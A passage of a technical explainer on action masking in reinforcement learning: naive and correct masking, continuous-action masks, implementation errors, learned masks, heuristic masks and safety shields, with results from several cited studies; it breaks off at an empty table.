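Because a masked action gets no gradient, the network never learns that it is invalid. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training lowers the logit of a valid action with a bad outcome, but not that of an invalid action. The raw logits can therefore rank an invalid action above a poor one, so the agent normally still needs its mask after training.

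### Naive masking

Naive masking samples actions with the mask but updates the policy with the unmasked probabilities. The mistake is easy to overlook because the agent never takes a forbidden action. In the four-action example, the agent samples from the probabilities 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33, but the learner uses the gradient (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). This lowers the third action's unmasked probability even though the agent could not try that action, so suppression can spread again.

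The harm this does depends on the advantage estimates. The average gradient on a forbidden action's logit is the negative of the action's unmasked probability times the average estimated advantage of the actions taken in that state. If the estimates average exactly zero in every state, the average gradient is also zero. Real estimates don't average exactly zero, so the forbidden logits drift. With correct masking, the gradient on these logits is zero however poor the estimates are.

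PPO adds a second problem, because it limits the ratio between an action's new and old probability, and that ratio can change when the agent's behaviour doesn't. Suppose the learner moves all of the third action's unmasked probability to the other three. Their probabilities each rise from 0.25 to 0.33, a ratio of 1.33, which is outside PPO's usual band. But the agent behaves as before, since it was already choosing each of the three a third of the time.

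In microRTS, naive masking nevertheless did fairly well. Its final return was 40 on the two middle maps and 38.5 on the largest. It reached 59.61 on the smallest map, higher than correct masking, because the agent learned to cross the map and harvest more resources on the other side. However, the KL divergence between successive policies was far higher than with any other method. The agent also took longer to master the task on larger maps, needing 11.74% of training on the smallest and 49.14% on the largest, where correct masking needed 18.38%. Huang and Ontañón expect that such abrupt policy changes could hurt performance on harder tasks.

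The same mismatch occurs when developers train language models with reinforcement learning, where each action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Some systems mask the less likely tokens when sampling, but then update with probabilities over the whole vocabulary. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) covers 55 training set-ups with a disclosed sampler, 7 of which did this without correcting for it. In single runs of one small model, the entropy of the token probabilities ended at 3.63 with the mismatch, and at 0.54 when the learner used probabilities rescaled over the tokens the sampler could have chosen. The mismatched run already included probability ratios meant to correct for the sampler, so such ratios aren't a reliable substitute for using the right mask.

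*Stale but Stable* (2026) gives the same remedy as step 6 of the procedure, which is to apply the sampler's stored mask inside the training softmax. Its experiments avoid the issue by sampling from the full vocabulary.

### Continuous actions

The mask for a continuous action, such as a motor command between −1 and 1, has to be a region of allowed values, because there is no list of logits to overwrite. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to keep the agent inside such a region, provided the region is convex (without dents or holes). Suppose, for example, that only commands between 0.2 and 0.6 are allowed in the current state.

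The ray mask shrinks the full range to fit the allowed region. If c is the centre of the region, a command a becomes

a′ = c + (d′/d) × (a − c)

where d′ is the distance from c to the edge of the allowed region in the direction of a, and d is the distance to the edge of the full range. In the example, c is 0.4. A command of 1 becomes 0.6, and a command of 0.7 becomes 0.4 + (0.2/0.6) × 0.3 = 0.5. The scaling doesn't depend on the learner's parameters, so the learner can use its ordinary gradient, computed for the command before scaling.

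With the generator mask, the agent chooses a position within the region instead of a command. The region must be a zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments together, such as a regular hexagon. Its points are c + Gβ, where c is the centre, the columns of G define the segments, and the agent chooses β, whose entries each lie between −1 and 1. In the example, c is 0.4 and G is 0.2, so β = 0.5 gives a command of 0.5. If G is an invertible square matrix, the ordinary gradient again applies. Otherwise, the learner needs a corrected formula.

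The distributional mask is closest to discrete masking. It sets the probability density to zero outside the allowed region and divides the rest by Z, the probability that the original distribution gave to that region. The gradient of Z is hard to compute in several dimensions, so Stolz and colleagues treated Z as a constant, which amounts to naive masking.

They tested the three masks with PPO on four simulated tasks, with ten seeds each. In Seeker, the agent has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The two quadrotor tasks require a drone to hold its position, and Walker2D is a two-legged robot with a limit on its total power. For comparison, one version replaced each forbidden command with a random allowed one. The average returns were:

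| Task | Share of commands allowed | No mask | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker2D | 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | too slow to test |

Masks did better than no mask in every environment. For the quadrotors, random replacement was about as good, so most of the benefit there came from keeping the drone within bounds. In Walker2D, the unmasked agent did badly because the simulation ended the attempt whenever the agent exceeded the power limit. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, ordinary PPO earned 2,178, slightly more than the best mask, with nearly all of its commands outside the allowed region. The mask made it possible to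 learn under the limit, but the limit itself may have reduced performance somewhat.

Masking can make training much slower. Training on Seeker took about three minutes without a mask and between 42 and 97 minutes with one, mainly because the program had to compute the allowed region at every step. On Walker2D, the distributional mask would have taken about 60 hours instead of 21 minutes. These masks mostly forbid unsafe commands. A region of physically impossible commands may take much less time to compute.

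A later paper tested whether the update should include Z after all. For example, suppose a one-dimensional policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mask allows only commands between 1 and 2. The average allowed command is then 1.38. If the agent tries 1.2 and does better than expected, the learner should shift probability towards lower commands. The correct gradient for the mean, which includes Z, does this, since it is 1.2 − 1.38 = −0.18. The naive gradient, which omits Z, is 1.2 − 0 = 1.2, which is larger and has the wrong sign.

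*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) compares the naive update with corrected updates that take Z into account, using PPO and an off-policy actor-critic method on three tasks. In two- and three-dimensional versions of Seeker, agents with the naive update struggled to learn or failed completely, while those with the corrected updates usually learned the task. The naive update also failed in most of the quadrotor tests. The exception was PPO with a many-sided allowed region, where it did slightly better than the corrected updates. For regions of that shape, the corrected updates could only approximate Z by treating the region as a box.

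Naive masking therefore did much more harm here than in microRTS. One likely reason is that the allowed region can be far from the centre of the unmasked distribution, as in the example.

### Implementation errors and how they show

Masking errors are hard to notice, because an agent with a faulty mask often still learns something. Each has a typical symptom:

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The update uses unmasked probabilities | KL divergence between successive policies is unusually high |
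| The update uses a mask from another step | Some stored actions have a probability of zero, and PPO's ratios are far from 1 |
| The Q-learning target has no mask | Value estimates exceed the highest possible return |
| The entropy bonus covers all actions | Entropy exceeds the logarithm of the number of allowed actions |
| The replacement logit isn't low enough | Invalid actions still occur |
| The mask forbids every action | Undefined values if the replacement is −∞; random forbidden actions if it is −10⁸ |
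| The program reads 1 as "forbidden" | The agent takes only invalid actions from the first step |
| Evaluation runs without the mask | Good returns in training, poor returns and many invalid actions in evaluation |

A replacement logit can make each forbidden action very unlikely and still be too high if there are many such actions. On the 24×24 map, suppose the two usable squares have logits of 1 and the 574 forbidden squares get −5. Each forbidden square is then about 400 times less likely than a usable one, but the forbidden squares together still receive 42% of the probability.

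PPO's probability ratios can reveal mismatched masks. On the first pass over a new batch, the learner hasn't changed yet, so every ratio should be exactly 1. If some aren't, the stored and recomputed probabilities probably used different masks. This check doesn't catch naive masking if the program leaves the mask out of both probabilities.

An infinite KL divergence can have a similar cause. In *Does KL loss make sense when using action masking in PPO?*, a question on a forum for the RLlib software, a user reports that the KL divergence and the total loss became infinite after they added a mask. The user wondered whether to remove the KL term, but couldn't tell whether the update used the masked probabilities. That is worth checking before removing the term, since a mismatch between masked and unmasked probabilities can make the divergence infinite.

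Evaluating without the mask is especially easy to do by accident. The documentation for *Maskable PPO*, a public implementation in SB3 Contrib, warns that users must replace the library's standard evaluation functions with versions that handle masks. The function that picks an action from a trained policy also needs the caller to supply the mask, and otherwise applies none. The library's tool for checking a new environment tries random actions without applying the mask, so an environment that crashes on invalid actions can fail the check even though its mask is correct.

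A masked agent can still make substantial errors in individual situations after its average reward has levelled off smoothly, so a smooth learning curve is not enough to show that it has learned well. *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle* (Song, 2026) found this in blackjack, where the available moves depend on the hand, by comparing trained agents' policies with exact action values for 4,600 decision situations. Designers can run the same kind of check on a version of their own task that is small enough to solve exactly.

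## Getting a mask when none is given

Masking requires a list of the valid actions at every step, which isn't always available. A simulator can usually produce the list because it contains the rules, but a robot trained in the simulator may have to act without the list after training. In other tasks, the list is unavailable even during training because the rules are unknown or because checking each action requires a long simulation, as in building design.

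### Removing the mask after training

The simplest option is to train with the mask and then switch it off. Huang and Ontañón tried this with their masked microRTS agents, which had all reached a return of 40:

| Map | Return without the mask | Steps spent on unusable squares (out of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 33.5 | 81 |
| 10×10 | 25.9 | 137 |
| 16×16 | 17.3 | 166 |
| 24×24 | 17.4 | 151 |

On the three larger maps, this still did far better than training with any of the penalties, but the best penalty did better on the smallest map.

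Some of the behaviour probably survives without the mask because training with it raises the logit of the worker's square. The mask usually leaves two squares, the base and the worker, and only orders to the worker earn rewards. The logits of the masked squares get no direct update. If the worker's logit ends up 5 above all the others, an agent without the mask would pick the worker 91% of the time on a map of 16 squares, but only 21% on a map of 576.

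Zabounidis and colleagues tested masked agents with predicted masks. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the return of their best masked agent fell from 45.6 to −0.9, which means that it lost health and achieved almost nothing. In the MiniHack corridor, returns fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. The masked network had never learned when "descend" was invalid, and gave it a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it did nothing. However, these agents had no trained predictor, so the low returns may overstate the harm of simply switching the mask off.

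### Teaching the policy to avoid invalid actions

While the true mask is still available, the designer can use it to teach the policy which actions to avoid. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* proposes an extra training cost:

λ × (total probability that the policy gives to invalid actions)

In the earlier example of four equally likely actions, with the third invalid and λ = 1, a step of size 1 lowers the third logit by 0.19 and raises each of the others by 0.06. Unlike a penalty in the reward, this update works even if the agent never tries the invalid action. But it also changes parameters that the network uses in other states, so it could again suppress actions in states where they are valid.

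Naive masking, which samples with the mask but updates the unmasked probabilities, also teaches something about validity. Let V be the total unmasked probability of the valid actions. An allowed action's unmasked probability π is its masked probability π′ times V, so

ln π(a|s) = ln π′(a|s) + ln V(s)

The naive gradient is therefore the correct masked gradient plus a term that changes V. In the four-action example with a return of 1, the extra term is +0.08 for each valid action and −0.25 for the invalid one. For this reason, *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the naive update as training the masked and unmasked policies in parallel, so the agent can later run without a mask. It recommends this approach for complex tasks and, for most others, an off-policy method that samples with the mask while improving the unmasked policy.

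The naive update is an uncertain teacher, though, because with exact advantages its effect on V averages out to zero.

### Feasibility classification

Zabounidis and colleagues train a separate predictor of the mask, a method they call feasibility classification:

1. Add one output per action to the policy network. Each output estimates the probability that its action is valid, using the same features φ(s) as the policy.
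2. Train the policy with PPO and the true mask as usual.
3. In the same updates, train the new outputs to match the true mask. This training also changes the shared features.
4. When the true mask is no longer available, allow the actions whose estimated probability of being valid is above 0.5.

Many prediction errors are harmless because the policy would hardly ever choose the action anyway. Step 3 therefore gives each action a weight of

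w(a) = π(a|s) × |ln π_true(a|s) − ln π_pred(a|s)|

where π_true is the policy with the true mask and π_pred is the policy with the predicted one. The weight is based on the action's contribution to the KL divergence between them. Wrongly forbidding an action with a probability of 0.5 counts hundreds of times as much as wrongly forbidding one with a probability of 0.001. Forbidden actions get a logit of −20 in this calculation, since probabilities of exactly zero would make some weights infinite.

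The researchers tested whether the network had learned to distinguish states where an action was valid from states where it wasn't by comparing its features in the two kinds of state. With masking alone, the correlation between the two sets of features was about 0.8. The classifier reduced it to about 0.4.

These are the Craftax returns for the most complex network. Focal loss, a common alternative to the KL weights, gives more weight to badly predicted examples but treats all actions alike.

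| Training | Return with true masks | Return with predicted masks |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and classifier, focal loss | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and classifier, KL weights | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Replacing true masks with predicted ones lowered the return of the agent with the KL-weighted classifier by 11%, from 48.8 to 43.2. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of only 2% because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the return of an agent that trained without any mask.

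An agent trained without a mask doesn't need one afterwards either, and its final return was about as good as with predicted masks. With the two simpler networks, predicted masks gave returns of 28.6 and 36.4, and unmasked training gave 26.9 and 36.7. The classifier's main advantages are therefore faster early learning and explicit predictions that people can inspect and correct.

The classifier was 99% accurate, but only 5 to 8 of the 43 actions are typically valid, so a classifier that labelled every action invalid would be right more than 80% of the time. With 43 actions to classify, a 1% error rate also means that the classifier misjudges an action in roughly two out of five states.

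### Learning from rejected actions

If there is no true mask even in training, the agent has to learn which actions are valid from its own attempts. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, did this for Zork, a text game in which the player types commands. Their agent chose from up to 1,227 commands, most of them senseless in any given place. The game rejects such commands with a message, which the researchers converted into an elimination signal of 1 for a rejected command and 0 otherwise.

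A Q-learner could learn from the rewards alone that a command does nothing, but slowly. Such a command delays everything else by one step, so its value is γ times the value of the state. With γ = 0.99 the difference is only 1%, which takes many samples to detect, whereas the elimination signal arrives immediately.

The agent uses two networks. One estimates Q, and the other, the action elimination network, predicts the signal. At regular intervals, the program fits a linear regression to the second network's features. This gives an estimate ê(s, a) of the signal and a margin of error b(s, a), which shrinks as the agent tries the command in similar states. The program removes a command only if

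ê(s, a) − b(s, a) > ℓ

where ℓ is a threshold, 0.6 in the experiments. The Q-learner then leaves the removed commands out of both its choices and its targets.

To see roughly how cautious this rule is, suppose the agent keeps trying one useless command in a state that shares no features with any other. With the researchers' scale for the margin and a standard regression setting, n rejections give ê = n/(n + 1) and b = √(0.5/(n + 1)). After six rejections, ê − b is 0.857 − 0.267 = 0.59, so the command remains available. After the seventh, it is 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625, and the rule removes the command. In practice, similar rooms share features, so rejections in one count as evidence in the others.

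If the expected signal is a linear function of fixed features and the margin is wide enough, then with high probability the rule never removes a valid action. The guarantee is only approximate for a neural network, because its features change during training.

In Zork, learning which commands to eliminate helped, but supplying a good list helped much more. In one quest, an agent that learned to eliminate commands from a set of 215 did about as well as one with a hand-picked list of 35. In the full game, the best scores averaged 16 with all 1,227 commands, while an earlier agent with about 500 commands had scored 8.8. The score was 39 when the researchers supplied only the 131 commands needed to finish the game, taken from a tutorial.

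### Known rules, unreadable states

Sometimes the designer knows the rules exactly but can't apply them because the agent sees only an image. In Sudoku, a digit may not appear twice in a row or column. To apply this rule to a picture of the board, a program first has to identify the digit in each cell.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to read the board without telling it what the digits are. The network's output sets the probabilities in a logical circuit, which gives each description of the board a probability and gives impossible ones, such as a cell that holds both a 1 and a 2, a probability of zero. The program takes the most likely description, checks each action's precondition against it, and masks the actions that fail.

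The only feedback is whether an action broke the rules. Suppose the network gives a 30% probability that a certain cell contains a 1, and the agent puts a 1 elsewhere in the same row. If this breaks the rules and no other cell could be responsible, the cell must have held a 1. Training raises that probability, and the mask can then forbid a 1 in the rest of the row and in the cell's column. In a test with a single failed move, this method made four related actions less likely, while a standard method that penalizes violations affected only the action it had tried.

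In 5×5 Sudoku with images, the method earned an average reward of 0.8 and broke a rule in 2.5% of episodes, while ordinary PPO earned −2.2 and broke a rule in every episode. The comparison favours the new method because PPO didn't have the rules. But when Han and colleagues replaced the circuit with an ordinary network, learning became highly unstable, so the logical structure seems to matter. They leave unknown or incorrect rules to future work. The circuit can grow exponentially with the number of facts and constraints, although the program has to build it only once.

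### How many mistakes are unavoidable

Reboul and colleagues studied how much return an agent must lose while it learns a mask. In their basic model, the agent knows the rewards and the effects of valid actions, but not which actions are valid. Each state-action pair has d known features φ(s, a), and its validity depends on a score:

score = φ(s, a) · u*

The action is valid if the score is positive. The weights u* are unknown, but each attempt reveals the pair's exact score. An invalid attempt ends the episode with no further reward.

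After each attempt, the agent keeps every u that fits all the scores so far. A pair is certified valid if all these u give it a positive score, certified invalid if they all give it a negative one, and uncertified otherwise. For example, suppose u* has two entries and a length of at most 1, and an action with features (1, 0) turns out to have a score of 0.6. The first entry of u* is then 0.6, and the second lies between −0.8 and 0.8. This settles some actions that the agent has never tried:

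| Features | Possible scores | Status |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.2 to 1.0 | Certified valid |
| (−1, 0.5) | −1.0 to −0.2 | Certified invalid |
| (0, 1) | −0.8 to 0.8 | Uncertified |

Each attempt at an uncertified pair gives a new equation for u*, and d independent equations determine u*. An agent that never repeats a known mistake therefore makes at most d mistakes. In episodes of H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, each mistake reduces the total reward by at most H.

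No algorithm can do much better than this on every problem. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its expected loss over T episodes is at least

(H/4) · min(T, d − 1)

To prove this, Reboul and colleagues use a state with N = d − 1 doors, only one of which is valid. A wrong door costs the whole episode, and its score reveals nothing about the others. If the valid door is equally likely to be any of them, the chance that the first t attempts all fail is at least (N − t)/N. Adding these chances over the first m = min(T, N) episodes gives an expected loss of at least

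H × m(2N − m − 1)/(2N) ≥ Hm/4

With ten doors, ten steps per episode and at least ten episodes, the sum is 45 and the simpler bound is 25.

An optimistic algorithm follows the best plan under the most favourable mask that fits the evidence. It loses at most H · min(T, d), so its worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. It can still do badly on problems where another way of exploring would lose less.

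Suppose there are 50 doors and episodes last 100 steps. One door leads to a total reward of 100, ten lead to a corridor worth at least 98, and the other 39 are invalid. At the end of the corridor, the agent can test any of the 50 actions, and each is valid there only if it is valid at the doors. Testing an action there gives a return only 2 below the best, because the agent has already collected 98.

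The optimistic agent never goes back to the corridor to run these tests, because every untried door might be worth 100 and the corridor can't be worth more than 99. It keeps trying doors at random, hitting 19.5 invalid ones on average and losing about 1,960 in total. An agent that uses the corridor as soon as it finds it hits 3.25 invalid doors on average and loses about 370.

Reboul and colleagues' alternative, λ-planning, uses only certified actions until it reaches an uncertified pair to test. It chooses the route with the lowest price:

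(best return under the most favourable mask − reward collected before the test) / probability of reaching the test

In the example, testing at a door has a price of 100, and testing at the end of the corridor has a price of (100 − 98)/1 = 2. On 1,000 small random problems, the two algorithms performed similarly when they started with no information. Both lost much less when they started with the mask of a similar task, and λ-planning then did better in all but the smallest problems.

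The main limitation is that this requires an exact score. A structural simulation might report how far a beam is from its limit, but a game usually reports only that a move is illegal. Each yes-or-no answer gives the agent an inequality instead of an equation, so it may need many more than d attempts.

### Wrongly allowing and wrongly forbidding

If a learned mask allows an invalid action, the agent can try it, fail and use the failure as a training example. But the agent never tries a valid action that the mask forbids, so its own data can't directly reveal that error. In the Sudoku method, for example, a misread digit can make the mask forbid a correct move, and only evidence from other moves can then correct the reading. Feasibility classification avoids this problem during training because the true mask labels every action, whether or not the agent tries it.

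This asymmetry affects where to set a classifier's threshold. Let p be the estimated probability that an action is valid, c the cost of trying it if it is invalid, and L the return lost by forbidding it if it is valid. Allowing the action has the lower expected cost if (1 − p)c < pL, which means

p > c/(c + L)

Suppose a wasted step loses 1 point, the action, if valid, earns 2 points more than the best alternative, and the situation will come up 50 more times. One failure is enough to correct a wrong permission, so c = 1. A wrong ban lasts through all 50 recurrences, so L = 50 × 2 = 100. The threshold should therefore be 1/101, or about 1%. At p = 0.05, the expected loss is 0.95 from allowing the action and 5 from forbidding it, yet the usual threshold of 0.5 would forbid it.

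The right threshold depends on the situation:

- If only one valid action in ten is worth using, L averages 10 and the threshold rises to 9%.
- If the classifier no longer learns, the agent may repeat a wrong permission all 50 times. Then c = 50, and the threshold is 50/150, or 33%.
- If one failure ends an episode worth 100 points, c = 100 and the threshold is 50%.

A low threshold can keep most of the benefit of masking. In a Craftax state with 7 valid actions, a mask that lets through a tenth of the 36 invalid ones would leave the agent with about 11 actions to choose from instead of 43.

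The calculation assumes that p is accurate, but a classifier with few examples of an action can be confidently wrong about it. The margin of error in Zahavy and colleagues' rule guards against this. If the agent has little experience with an action in similar states, the margin is wide and the action stays available.

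## Restricting actions by rules of thumb and safety models

Most of the masks described so far were meant to remove only invalid actions. Designers can also mask valid actions that look unwise or dangerous, but they risk removing the best action.

### From a rule to a mask

A rule of thumb takes a state s and suggests an action h(s). A mask that allowed only h(s) would make the learner a copy of the rule, so Stappert and colleagues leave some room around the suggestion. If the actions have a natural order, the mask can allow a band:

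m(s, a) = 1 if |h(s) − a| ≤ M, and 0 otherwise

The warehouse rule from the first section suggests ordering 85 boxes when 15 remain. With M = 20, the learner may order 65 to 105 boxes. A one-sided mask allows every action with a ≥ h(s), or every action with a ≤ h(s). It is useful when the designer knows which kind of error is worse. For example, a hospital pharmacy would rather hold too much of a drug than run out.

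The width M determines how wrong the rule can be before the mask does harm. If the best order is 60 boxes, a band of 20 excludes it but one of 30 includes it. A wider band can only reduce the largest gap δ, and therefore the bound δ/(1 − γ) on the lost return, but it gives the learner more actions to explore.

Some actions have no useful order. In the paint shop, lane 3 is no more similar to lane 4 than to lane 1, so a band around "store the car in lane 3" makes no sense. The designer can still enforce the rule in the states where it applies and allow every action in other states. Masks for proved-optimal actions have the same form, allowing only the optimal actions in states where the designer knows them.

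Two masks m₁ and m₂ can be combined by conjunction or by priority. Conjunction allows an action only if both masks allow it, so it can leave the agent with no allowed action, as with the paint shop's two proved-optimal moves. Priority avoids this conflict by ranking the masks. It applies m₁ in every state where m₁ forbids an action, and m₂ in all other states.

Priority has a drawback too, because m₂ has no effect in any state where m₁ forbids an action. A mask for invalid actions forbids something in almost every state, so ranking it first would leave the other masks with almost no effect. Stappert and colleagues therefore rank their masks for good decisions by priority, then combine the result with the invalid-action mask by conjunction.

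### Paint-shop scheduling

Stappert and colleagues tested such masks with PPO on three problems from operations research. In the paint shop, the first mask removed invalid actions, and two more enforced the two moves proved optimal. A fourth mask, with the lowest priority, enforced the unproved rule of storing cars by colour.

The buffers ranged from two lanes of two places to eight lanes of eight, and the cars came in 5, 10 or 15 colours. For each buffer size, the researchers generated ten random sequences of 100 cars. Agents with more masks generally caused fewer colour changes. The benefit was almost negligible with the smallest buffer, but with the largest, agents with all four masks caused about half as many colour changes as agents with none.

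Masks also sped up learning. With 10 colours and a 4×4 buffer, the agent without masks took 500,000 steps to reach a positive reward, whereas the agent that masked invalid actions earned one from the first episode.

The halving reflects the combined effect of the rule of thumb and the other masks. Without masks, the agent had to learn which actions were invalid, at a penalty of 10 per attempt, and find the two proved-optimal moves. The masks for invalid actions and for these two moves can't lower the best achievable result. Only the storage rule could, but it seems to have helped more than it hurt, since results generally improved with each added mask.

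### Peak-load control

In the second problem, a company must keep its electricity load below 1.24 all day. Every 15 minutes, the agent can switch off the air conditioning for one period, but the law allows this only three times a day. The agent observes the last load, a forecast of the next one and the number of switch-offs left. At the end of the day it gets a reward of 1 if the load stayed below the limit and −1 if it didn't.

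The mask allows a switch-off only if the forecast load is at or above a threshold. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the forecast error. The figures are the percentage of 100 test days on which the agent kept the load below the limit:

| Forecast error σ | No mask, or threshold 0.20 to 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
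| 0.10 | 0 | 46 | 74 | 85 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 23 | 31 | 61 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 17 | 23 | 48 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 34 |

The unmasked agent never learned, probably because it used up its switch-offs too early in the day. An untrained agent that chooses by coin flip uses up all three after six periods on average, or an hour and a half into the day. The chance that it has any left after five hours is about 1 in 5,000. If the peaks come later than that, nearly every day ends with a reward of −1, and the agent has almost no successful days to learn from. A low threshold probably doesn't help, because the load is above it for much of the day.

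A strict mask can also forbid the right action. If the true load will be 1.30 and σ is 0.20, the forecast falls below 1.20 about 31% of the time, and the mask then forbids the switch-off that would have kept the load under the limit. Success still rose with the threshold in every row with forecast errors, so within this range easier exploration helped more than losing useful actions hurt. Raising the threshold far enough above 1.24 would reverse this, because the mask would forbid switch-offs that the company needs.

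The strictest mask almost solves the problem by itself. With perfect forecasts, a fixed rule that switches off the air conditioning whenever the forecast reaches 1.24 would succeed on any day the agent could manage. Stappert and colleagues don't report how such a rule performs with noisy forecasts, so it's unclear how much the learner adds. They also used the same load curve throughout, and a threshold that works for one curve may not work for another.

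### Inventory management

In the third problem, the rule was good in one version of the task and poor in another. Demand averages 5 items per period. The agent can order up to 100 items in multiples of 10, and orders arrive after four periods or, in a second version, after a random delay of one to eight periods. Holding an item for one period costs 1, and losing a sale because the shelf is empty costs either 1 or 4.

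The rule of thumb is a base-stock rule: order enough to bring the stock on the shelf plus all orders on the way up to a fixed level S. The best level is 18 when a lost sale costs 1 and 25 when it costs 4. One mask allowed orders within 10 items of the rule's suggestion, and the other allowed orders at least as large as the suggestion. These are the average costs per period:

| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Band | One-sided |
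|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

When lost sales were expensive, the masks lowered costs by 2% to 5%. When lost sales were cheap, the masks raised costs by about 4% with fixed delivery times, and by 9% and 16% with random ones.

The base-stock rule ignores when the orders on the way will arrive. This would be harmless if customers waited for their goods, in which case the rule is provably optimal. When sales are lost, the timing matters. Suppose demand is exactly 5 per period, a new order would take four periods to arrive, and the level S is 18. Compare two warehouses:

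- The first has 18 items on the shelf and none on the way. It sells all 18 before the new order arrives, so the new order meets an empty shelf.
- The second has an empty shelf, and 18 items will arrive in three periods. It loses 15 sales while it waits, then sells 5 items in the fourth period. It still has 13 left when the new order arrives.

The second warehouse needs a much smaller order, but the rule gives the same order for both because each has a total of 18. If the customers had waited, 15 of the late items would have gone to them straight away, and both warehouses would be two items short after four periods.

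When a lost sale is expensive, a good policy holds enough stock that the shelf is rarely empty. Whether customers would have waited then matters little, so the rule is nearly right, and it approaches the optimal policy as the cost of a lost sale rises without limit. When a lost sale costs no more than holding one item for one period, a good policy lets the shelf run empty more often, and cases like the second warehouse become common.

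In those cases the rule orders too much. This fits the finding that the one-sided mask, which forbids smaller orders, did worse than the band. Losses were even larger with random delivery times, possibly also because Stappert and colleagues used the same levels S as for fixed delivery times.

An agent without a mask could in principle learn any policy that a masked agent can. The masks' advantage when lost sales are expensive therefore means that the unmasked agent failed to find a better policy within its million training steps. With more training or a better learning algorithm, this advantage might disappear. The masks' disadvantage when lost sales are cheap is harder to remove through training, because the mask rules out the better orders.

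Each figure in the peak-load and inventory tables comes from a single trained policy, which the researchers evaluated 100 times. These evaluations average out luck in the demand or the forecasts, but not luck in training. A second training run could plausibly change a cost by a few per cent, so the smaller differences in the inventory table are uncertain, although their direction is the same for both delivery times. Luck is much less likely to explain the rise from 0% to 100% in the peak-load table. Stappert and colleagues also don't report the cost of following the base-stock rule without learning.

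A designer can use the base-stock idea without a mask. The learner chooses a target level S in each state, and the program orders the difference between S and the current total. At first, the learner behaves roughly like the rule. But it can still place an order of any size, because it can choose a low target for the second warehouse and a high one for the first.

### How a shield decides

A shield uses a danger model, which describes how the environment can change in ways that matter for safety and lists the unsafe states. The model can leave out rewards.

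*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) presents a shield for a two-player version of the video game Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors to collect apples and loses if it crashes into either snake's body. Before the agent's snake reaches a crossing, the shield computes a risk for each corridor, which is the probability of a collision within the next 15 steps if the snake takes that corridor and then always makes the safest choice.

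The shield can compare the risk with an absolute limit, such as 0.01. If no action is below the limit, it allows only the safest one. With a relative limit, it allows an action if

ρ × risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest action

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1, only the safest actions remain. The two kinds of limit can give quite different results:

| Risks of three corridors | Allowed with an absolute limit of 0.01 | Allowed with a relative limit, ρ = 0.5 |
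|---|---|---|
| 0.005, 0.01, 0.20 | First and second | First and second |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 | First only | First and second |
| 0, 0.001, 0.20 | First and second | First only |

The last row shows a weakness of the relative limit. If one action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, even a risk of one in a thousand.

The shield can block unsafe actions before the agent chooses, which makes it an action mask. It can also replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it, often with the action of an existing controller that the designer trusts. Blocking interferes less because the agent can still pick any safe action. Replacing requires checking only the chosen action, which helps when there are too many actions to check them all.

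Replacing actions also complicates learning. Suppose the agent chooses to turn left, the shield makes it turn right, and it collects an apple. If the program records the apple as the result of turning left, the agent learns to value an action it never carried out. An off-policy learner can record the right turn instead, but that isn't enough for an on-policy method such as PPO.

The shield also has to look far enough ahead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested different look-aheads in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, each 100 steps long. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agents took the risky road and 40.1% of their episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, they took the safe road.

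In another task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. Here a longer look-ahead made the agent steadily safer, but also reduced its reward:

| Steps of look-ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The right setting depends on how bad a crash would be, which the designer has to decide. Computing time may also limit the choice. In Snake, a look-ahead of up to 17 steps always took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

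### Training with a shield, then removing it

Könighofer and colleagues found that shields improved rewards during training. With a simple form of Q-learning, an agent with a shield won 96 of 100 games after training, while an agent trained without one won 54. Agents that used deep networks also earned more during training with a shield.

The results changed once the researchers removed the shield. In one experiment, they rewarded the agent for winning in any way, including by cutting off its opponent, which encouraged it to take risks. Some of the shields were "informed", meaning that they also gave the learner a penalty of 100 for each action they blocked. After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without:

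| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
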